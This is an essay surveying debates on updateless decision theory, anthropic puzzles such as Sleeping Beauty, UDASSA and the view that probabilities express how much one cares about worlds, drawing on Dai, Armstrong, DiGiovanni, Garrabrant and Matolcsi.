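Fixing the value of not existing at zero also causes a problem. Adding 100 to every utility normally doesn't change an agent's decisions, but here it raises the value of an existing world relative to that fixed zero. An agent that could decide whether to bring itself into existence might then decide differently.

Dai considered a similar agent in *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011). It starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. Such an agent becomes selfish without being born with a description of itself, which is why Dai thought it a possible model of human beings. But before the toss it wants to pay Omega if the coin lands heads, and after seeing heads it refuses. It would therefore rewrite itself before the toss if it could.

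In a simpler case from a comment on the post, you are about to be copied, and one copy will have to choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, you want it to choose the two units for the other copy because you expect to become both, but a selfish copy will take the one unit for itself. Dai could not decide whether people should keep their selfish values fixed as they are now or return to the values they would have had before their first observation, which would not have been selfish at all.

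### Sleeping Beauty

The Sleeping Beauty problem also centres on copying and forgetting. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) sets out the two usual answers. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, Beauty keeps the ordinary probabilities of the worlds and treats herself as a random member of her reference class, the relevant group of observers in whichever world is real. She always expected to wake up, so waking teaches her nothing, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Under the *self-indication assumption*, she treats herself as a random member of the set of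 all observers who might exist. Only one of the three possible wakings comes after heads, and all three feel the same, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

Suppose that at each waking Beauty can take a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. She wins $2 if the coin lands heads and loses $2 if it lands tails, because she then makes the bet twice. The bet breaks even on average, which Matolcsi takes to imply a probability of 1/3 for heads. If the two tails wakings counted only once, she would lose $1 on tails, and the break-even bet would be $1 against $1, which implies 1/2.

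Matolcsi then replaces the money with chocolate. At each waking, Beauty chooses between a piece if the coin landed heads and a piece if a new random number between 0 and 1 is below *p*. Her probability of heads is the *p* at which she has no preference. If two pieces are twice as good as one, even though she forgets the first, choosing the coin is worth 1/2 and choosing the random number is worth *p*/2 + 2*p*/2. These are equal when *p* is 1/3, so her probability of heads is again 1/3.

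But she might think that having exactly the same experience twice is no better than having it once. All that matters then is the chance of at least one piece. With the random number, this chance is *p* after heads and 1 − (1 − *p*)² after tails. She has no preference when

1/2 = *p*/2 + (1 − (1 − *p*)²)/2

which simplifies to *p*² − 3*p* + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. It is less than 1/2 because tails gives her two separate chances at the chocolate. If one random number served for both wakings, the answer would be 1/2. So Beauty's "probability of heads" depends on how she values repeated experiences and on how the bet works, although nobody disagrees about the coin.

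Armstrong builds a theory on this dependence. He assumes only what all sides accept, namely that the coin is fair, that copies in identical situations make the same decision, and that Beauty has some definite set of values. At each waking she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total winnings of all her wakings, buying at price *x* is worth ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − 3*x*/2, so she pays up to £2/3. If she cares about the average, buying is worth ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*, so she pays up to £1/2.

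To study selfishness, Armstrong has the researchers create one woman if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. The two possible women are called Beauty and Snow White.

| What Beauty cares about | Highest price she will pay | Implied probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Total winnings of all copies | £2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average winnings per copy | £1/2 | 1/2 |
| Herself alone, and nobody if only Snow White exists | £2/3 | 1/3 |
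| Herself, or Snow White if only Snow White exists | £1/2 | 1/2 |

The self-sampling assumption gives answers that depend on who belongs to the reference class, which is a familiar difficulty. In Armstrong's account, choosing the class becomes choosing whom to care about. Suppose Beauty wants to raise the average welfare of a population made up of her copies and any other people. She pays up to 50p if there are no others, about 65p if there are ten, and just under £2/3 if there are very many.

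Armstrong describes his theory as UDT applied to problems about observers. Its result supports the caring interpretation, since it makes a dispute about probabilities depend on values. But every calculation still gives the coin a probability of one half, which Armstrong treats as an ordinary probability and Dai would treat as equal care for the two worlds.

### The case for updating anyway

Dai wrote in the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that puzzles about observers first led him towards UDT. He said it looked more like a clear advance in the early days because it seemed to solve several problems at once. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) that the puzzles are weaker evidence against updating than people suppose. Under EDT (evidential decision theory), an agent chooses the act with the best expected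 consequences given that the agent performs it.

The main objection to combining EDT with the self-indication assumption is that an agent who uses both can accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose that on Sunday Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, and at each waking she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average, so she takes it. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3. She also knows that if the coin landed tails, she will make the same choice at both wakings, so accepting would win her $12 in all. The second bet therefore seems to be worth (2 × 12 − 19)/3, or about $1.67, and she takes it too. On heads she wins $17 and loses $19, and on tails she loses $14 and wins $12, so she loses $2 either way. She has counted the second tails waking twice, once in the probability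 and once in the winnings. An updateless agent counts it only in the winnings, values the second bet at ½ × 12 − ½ × 19 = −$3.50, and turns it down.

DiGiovanni answers that if Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, EDT recommends that she commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she has to decide with the beliefs she has when she wakes. She then has evidence for tails, and he sees no reason for her to choose as if it were still Sunday. He also finds it odd for beliefs about the world to depend on one's decision theory or on whether one is selfish. He argues that the self-indication assumption has an independent justification if "I" means a first-person perspective that could have been any observer's, and if such a perspective is more likely to exist in a world with more observers.

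He adds that refusing to update doesn't always prevent losses. Ten people enter a room. On heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and on tails they all do. Anyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone who doesn't update on getting a jacket, and who considers only her own winnings, thinks the bet is worth ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = $2. But before the toss, she had a 1/20 chance of getting a jacket and winning, and a ½ chance of getting one and losing, so a policy of accepting was worth 1/20 × 5 − ½ × 1 = −$0.25. This is a good objection to EDT without updating, but not to UDT, because an updateless agent evaluates the policy from before the toss and refuses the bet.

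In the comments, Dai replied that anyone who expects their future self to act against their present preferences has a reason to become updateless. Most agents in the universe would then descend from agents that became updateless, and he found it strange that almost no one would update if updating is correct. This didn't trouble DiGiovanni, because those agents had predecessors who bound them and he has none. "I simply don't care about counterfactual worlds," he wrote.

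Dai then asked DiGiovanni to imagine deciding, years from now, to become updateless from the standpoint of his 2024 self. He asked why DiGiovanni wouldn't go back further, to his standpoint at fifteen, and treat his failure to make the change then as a historical accident he could still correct. DiGiovanni said there was no mistake to correct from his present perspective. He takes the first interpretation on Dai's list, in which only one world is real, and doesn't think forming beliefs means asking how much he cares about different worlds.

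He believes the tails world does not exist, so after seeing heads he has no reason to give up $100 for it unless he has already committed to doing so. Someone who accepts the caring interpretation could describe him as an agent whose care narrows with each observation, like the one Dai considered in 2011. That description would not show that he is mistaken, and Dai did not say he was. Dai wrote that his own position was essentially the same as in 2011, and that he was still unsure whether to freeze selfish values or rewind them.

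## Whether the weights can be chosen freely

If the weights on worlds only express care, someone could decide to care most about the worlds where everything goes well. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* complained to Dai that a creationist and a rational atheist would then differ only in taste. The commenter pointed out that the world could kill you under the simplicity prior that scientists use, and asked why you shouldn't instead adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, under which things happen to turn out as you want.

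Dai replied that thinking something doesn't make it so. He said that choosing the weights, like choosing a utility function, is a matter for moral philosophy, and that the right decisions then follow from both. In his view, people don't adopt the wishful prior because it isn't the one they have, much as they don't change their utility function to make everything infinitely good. He asked the commenter to imagine a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real, and asked whether they would then start putting all their money into lottery tickets. If not, he suggested, they already cared more about simple worlds. The commenter called this a good point.

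Suppose a $2 lottery ticket wins $1 million in worlds that hold a ten-millionth of a person's care. The ticket is worth ten cents to her, so she doesn't buy it. If she gave half her care to worlds where it wins, it would be worth $500,000. Hardly anybody behaves as if they cared like that, and wanting to win doesn't show that they do. A LessWrong user once asked another defender of caring weights why he hadn't walked into a casino and tried caring very hard about winning. Someone else explained that wanting to win means preferring the worlds where one wins. A gambler who shifted her care to those worlds wouldn't mind what happens to her in the worlds where she loses.

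Dai's critic also raised a subtler version of the objection, asking why anyone should work on the difficult worlds when there are infinitely many where things go well by default. Dai can answer this, because worlds that the wishful gambler cannot affect make no difference when she compares her options. Even if she gives them 99 per cent of her care, the other 1 per cent will settle all her decisions. Worlds where some particular folly is rewarded are more troublesome. The commenter imagined one in which people get what they want in proportion to how much of their skin they have covered in red paint. Someone who cared enough about that world would paint herself red, and no calculation could show her that she had made a mistake.

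The lottery question therefore shows that most people's weights are not wishful, but it doesn't show that wishful weights would be wrong. Dai held that preferences are still open to argument, though arguments about them are generally weaker than arguments about rationality. Another commenter objected that it would be irrational for a goal-driven mind to ask others to change its goals. Dai answered that people, unlike ideal agents, don't have well-defined preferences, and that it would make little sense to fill the gaps at random just to resemble an ideal agent. Nesov added that an argument can reveal a preference without changing it, just as running a program reveals an output that its code already determined.

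This is a believable account of how people with vague preferences might settle their weights, but it includes no argument to persuade someone whose odd weights survive reflection. Matolcsi imagines a person who cares only about worlds where a teapot floats in the asteroid belt. He would suggest more philosophy, a little meditation and some time playing with a toddler, but if that didn't change the person's mind, he would have no further argument.

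### What a coin's record is worth

Dai's critic did not fully concede. They had tried wishing for things when they were younger, without success, and took this as evidence that their experience would go on following simple rules. They admitted that this is rather like saying that only one simple world is real. But a world where wishes start to work tomorrow contains the same memories, so the memories are evidence against it only for someone who already gives it little weight.

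Coins raise the same difficulty. Past tosses can still matter a great deal for decisions, although one of Dai's commenters worried that they would no longer mean anything. Suppose an agent divides her care equally between two groups of worlds. In the first, she gives heads and tails equal shares of her care at every toss, and in the second, she gives heads nine times as much as tails. Before any tosses, she will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads. Then she sees five heads in ten tosses. Her response matters only in worlds containing that record, and the first group gives the record about 165 times as much weight as the second does (0.5¹⁰ against 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵). She will now pay only about 50 cents, so the record has changed her behaviour just as it would change a Bayesian's.

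A run of heads leads an agent to expect more heads because of how she spread her care across worlds to begin with. Another agent might care most about worlds where coins that have landed heads unusually often start landing tails, and she would expect tails after the same run. A Bayesian with a strange enough prior would do the same, so this problem isn't unique to the caring interpretation. But someone who believes in one real world can call the strange prior a mistaken opinion about that world, while Dai can only call it an unusual thing to care about.

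The caring interpretation does less well at explaining the record. One of Dai's defenders said that a person who cared only about seeing tails would be wrong "in about half the worlds", but that comparison needs a way of counting worlds that doesn't depend on what she cares about. Counting every sequence of tosses equally works for a fair coin, since 672 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses contain four, five or six heads, and nearly all longer sequences are close to half heads. But most sequences don't look like the record of a coin that lands heads two times in three, so equal counting fails there. A measure of care can guide bets on such a coin, but it doesn't explain why the coin behaves as it does.

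### A weight that nobody chooses

A believer in reality fluid can say that the wishful thinker is wrong. The best-known theory of this kind is UDASSA, which Dai came up with and later abandoned. The name combines the universal distribution with the "absolute self-selection assumption". In *Summary of UDASSA*, the programmer Hal Finney divides conscious experience into observer-moments, each too short to contain any noticeable change. Under this assumption, you should think of your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with the odds given by the universal distribution.

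Finney suspects that the programs contributing most to the weight of a moment like ours have two parts, one that produces a universe and one that finds the observer in it. If the first part takes 300 bits and the second takes 100, the moment's weight is about 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰. A moment in the same universe that takes ten more bits to find has about a thousandth of that weight. Finney treats these weights as part of what exists, regardless of what anybody cares about. He concedes that his rule seems to imply you might be a table or the number 3, and he restricts it to things similar to people in nature and complexity.

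One advantage of UDASSA is that its totals are finite. It weights universes by simplicity and divides each universe's weight among the moments within it, so the weights of all moments add up to a finite amount. Without that division, the total could be infinite. If a universe with a description of *n* bits has weight 1 in 2ⁿ and contains 2ⁿ inhabited planets, each counted at the universe's full weight, its planets have a total weight of 1, and there may be such a universe for every *n*. With the division, the total *value* is also finite, provided no moment can be better than some fixed limit. Without a limit, moments with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on could have values 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each would add 1 to the total.

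UDASSA also deals with Boltzmann brains, which form when drifting atoms come together by chance. If the universe lasts forever after its stars burn out, infinitely many of these brains will eventually form and outnumber ordinary ones. Matolcsi first argued that each has negligible weight, because the wait for any particular brain is so long that specifying when it appears takes roughly as many bits as the brain has atoms. A commenter then found a shorter description: take an ordinary brain and look for its first copy among the drifting atoms. This adds only a fixed number of bits to the ordinary brain's description. If it adds 20, the chance-formed copy has about a millionth of the ordinary brain's weight. Matolcsi accepted the correction but still considers the paradox largely solved, since a millionth is small and he can do little for such brains anyway.

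The original theory also needs a change to handle random events. A thousand random coin tosses take about a thousand bits to describe, so the theory gives more weight to observers whose apparently random tosses come from a short hidden rule. In the version Matolcsi prefers, a short program can describe a whole probability distribution from which moments are drawn, so describing a world with real randomness no longer takes extra bits for each toss.

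### Why Dai gave it up

Dai explained his change of mind in two messages to the everything-list, a mailing list about theories in which all possible worlds exist. In the first, which he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai imagined that a mad scientist has uploaded your mind to a computer. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 more copies of you. You must then say whether it landed on 0, and he will support your family financially if you are right.

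Across the ten equally weighted outcomes there are 100 copies of you, 91 of them in the universe where the die landed on 0. UDASSA therefore gives that outcome a probability of 0.91. Dai would still answer "no", because that supports his family in nine universes and "yes" supports it in only one, regardless of how many copies of him are in each. A commenter on the repost replied that 0.91 may still be correct, as long as you remember that the family gets paid once per universe and not once per copy. That seems right. The example shows that the probability of being in a given universe is a poor guide to this decision, but such a probability may still exist.

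Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, objected that the universal distribution requires choosing a universal machine and covers only computation, which is a small part of mathematics. He saw no way to be sure that the rest doesn't exist. He had tried replacing programs with descriptions in set theory, giving more weight to structures with shorter descriptions. But this required choosing a set theory, and the measure still left out a device that could decide the truth of every statement about sets. He worried that people might build UDASSA into an AI, which would then never believe in anything uncomputable, whatever evidence it saw. Bruno Marchal, another member of the list, replied that even a simple system of arithmetic can establish that uncomputable things exist. This doesn't fully answer Dai's objection, since a program can prove theorems about uncomputable functions and still give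 zero weight to worlds that contain them.

Dai concluded that if observer-moments are not drawn at random, there is no need for an objective measure over them. The weights that matter are on the outcomes a decision affects, and these can express how much one cares about each outcome. He had therefore reached the fourth interpretation two years before he listed it. Dai's conclusion does not follow if the measure has another use, and Finney also wanted it to explain why we see a simple universe.

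### Obelisks and missing evidence

Matolcsi's 2026 objections start from people's ability to change the length of their own descriptions. In a universe full of civilisations, "the one with the largest golden obelisk" is a short description. The civilisation that builds that obelisk gains reality fluid, so its neighbours have a reason to build a larger one, and the race uses up resources that could have improved people's lives. He means the obelisk as a joke, but he thinks civilisations that took UDASSA seriously would compete in some equally silly way, perhaps by calculating distant digits of pi.

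He also imagines people who want to live in a world without death. They write a program that describes such a world, with copies of their own minds in it. The program is very long, so the world has almost no reality fluid. They then print the program and paste copies all over the galaxies. A short program can now produce that world by running our universe, finding the most common text in it, and running that text as a program, so the world becomes more real.

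Both schemes exploit one particular measure of simplicity, and someone who believed in a different kind of reality fluid might escape them. A more general problem is the lack of evidence about where the fluid is. If the far side of a room had very little of it, Matolcsi would notice nothing when he walked there. A defender could answer that UDASSA leads us to expect a simple universe and that we do seem to live in one. Matolcsi replies that one's present moment is a single, unreliable data point, since most of the fluid might be in worlds with seven spatial dimensions, whose inhabitants like to simulate worlds with three.

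The same objection applies to the ordinary view that only one world is real, since no observation could show that a completely separate world doesn't exist. The objection is a reason to drop the fluid only if something else can replace it. Matolcsi thinks preferences can, because someone who knew exactly where the fluid was would still have to decide whether to care about it.

### Caring about simple worlds

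Scott Garrabrant had already taken this step in 2014, in an imaginary conversation he posted on LessWrong under the name Coscott. One speaker tells the other about creatures that have evolved in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to a few simple rules. Their civilisation faces destruction, and the second speaker hopes they survive. He still hopes so after hearing that nobody is running the simulation any more, because he cares about what the rules lead to whether or not a computer works it out. When he hears that the rules actually take millions of bits to describe, his hope is much weaker, but he still has some.

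Garrabrant believes that all mathematical worlds have the same status and that the word "exists" doesn't distinguish any of them from the rest. He cares about worlds in proportion to their simplicity, so he makes the same decisions as someone who thinks simple worlds are more likely to be real. When asked why he finds himself in a simple world if all worlds are equal, he replies that the question makes no sense, because calling this unlikely would already require a measure of how much each world exists.

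Some readers thought this was unfair to people in complicated worlds. A world whose description is 20 bits longer counts for about a millionth as much, although its inhabitants suffer just as we do. Garrabrant answered that he was comparing infinite collections of worlds, and that there is no fact about which collection is larger. If each world comes from an infinite tape of random bits and he cares about every tape equally, simple worlds automatically get more care, just as they get more weight in the universal distribution. His critics noted that this still depends on the language the tapes are written in.

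A reader remarked that Garrabrant's weights would need a finite sum. Garrabrant agreed that his care had limits, since a finite mind can look only at finite pieces of an infinite multiverse, but he did not find them arbitrary. He saw them as limits on himself, whereas a limited measure of existence would be a limit built into reality. The reader suspected that with better mathematics he would come to care about more. Another said there was a limit to this, because a mathematician who accepts new ideas by one consistent standard will always leave out some stronger mathematics. A third pointed out that a finite mind can care about the whole multiverse as long as the rule for doing so is simple enough, and Garrabrant conceded this. For example, the rule "halve the weight for every extra bit" is short but covers infinitely many worlds.

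So the fact that minds are finite doesn't justify an arbitrary choice of weights, though it does limit the choice. If a person's way of caring fits into a program of *k* bits, the weight she gives any world is at most about 2ᵏ times the weight the universal distribution gives it. But for a rule as complicated as a human brain, 2ᵏ is so large that this limit rules out very little in practice.

The most damaging question in these discussions was whether someone who believes that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter could defend his belief by saying that he cares more about the copies of himself who live near such a teapot. In a large enough universe, some of his copies do. Garrabrant admitted that there was no objective difference between this defence and his own. From his point of view, simple worlds really do matter more, just as killing really is bad, but he could not prove either claim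 to someone who disagreed. Garrabrant's weights lead to ordinary behaviour, but this is therefore not evidence for his view, because almost any view would lead to ordinary behaviour given suitable weights.

### Starting from other kinds of care

Matolcsi agrees with Garrabrant that the weights are preferences, but he doesn't love mathematics as much. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), the last post in his sequence, he calls it "cheating" to start with a simplicity prior, because such a prior appeals to people only after they have seen how well simple physics works. If a voice from a burning bush announced that this was the most just of all worlds and full of spirits, he wouldn't want to walk away on the grounds that he had already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds.

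His alternative is Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC). He lists many distributions over worlds and moments and gives each a share of his care. The utility available under each one is bounded. If he gives 2 per cent of his care to a distribution covering all of space and time, with later moments counting for less, then filling the universe with joy achieves only that 2 per cent. Learning that there are a hundred times as many stars doesn't raise it to 200 per cent. An infinite reward promised under one unlikely story therefore cannot outweigh everything else.

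Matolcsi puts only about 0.1 per cent of his care on mathematically simple worlds. Nearly all the rest goes to distributions he calls "mystical", which favour, for example, the most dramatic worlds, the best or the worst. Someone who acted on those shares directly would live very strangely. He argues that a person who has seen an orderly world should not, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. Objects all fall at the same rate, and there are no dragons. Someone who sees this can affect the simple worlds directly, so the full 0.1 per cent counts.
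2. To affect the most dramatic world from here, he needs an odd story, perhaps that a god in that world takes a special interest in people from simple ones. If he himself gives simplicity only 0.1 per cent, he should give such stories 0.1 per cent too, and he cuts this to a quarter because they are unnatural. That leaves about 0.025 per cent.
3. The mystical share of his influence is now 0.025 out of 0.125, or 20 per cent.
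4. He seems to live at a crucial time for the future of simple worlds, while a god might be just as interested in a medieval peasant. He lowers the share to 10 per cent.
5. He has almost no idea what would please such a god, so he lowers it to 1 per cent.

The remaining 1 per cent is a reason to cultivate virtue, and maybe to call his grandparents more often. One commenter asked what kind of update this could be if there are no probabilities. Matolcsi replied that it is a policy, like "get a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons", under which someone who has seen no dragons doesn't get a sword.

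The observations partly determine the result, since the same policy would have him buying a sword in a different world. But he calls the numbers "kind of made up". The exact value of the 0.1 per cent hardly matters, because it appears on both sides of the comparison and nearly cancels. The result depends much more on the assumption that his own liking for simplicity matches the chance of a god's interest in it. If the figure for the god's interest were 1 per cent and the figure for his own liking stayed at 0.1, the mystical share in step 3 would be about 71 per cent instead of 20. When a commenter asked why the two figures should be related, Matolcsi said that both reflect how weird it is to value mathematically simple physics. That is a guess about what gods are like, and the extra cut to a quarter is a judgement that some stories are less believable than others. Both look like ordinary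 judgements of plausibility, which OSAC was supposed to replace but uses here to arrive at ordinary conduct.

A puzzle about physics illustrates how much freedom remains in choosing the weights. Two theories each describe a million worlds and seem equally convincing. On theory A all the worlds can support life, and on theory B only one can. The self-indication assumption makes B about a million times less likely than A, which Matolcsi finds too harsh. He uses one distribution over all the life-supporting worlds, nearly all of which belong to A, and adds a separate distribution for each theory's life-supporting worlds, each with a tenth as much weight. B then gets 0.05 out of a total of 0.6, or 8.3 per cent, which sounds about right to him. B would get 14.3 per cent if the separate distributions each had a fifth as much weight, and almost nothing without them.

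He treats obelisks and printed worlds similarly, declaring that he doesn't care about such tricks. He considers subjectivity a major drawback of OSAC and worries that he could keep adjusting the weights until a puzzle came out the way he wanted. To test this, he would like other people to work through new puzzles separately and see whether they reach the same answers. Agreement would show that their preferences are alike, but it would not help with the person who wants the teapot.
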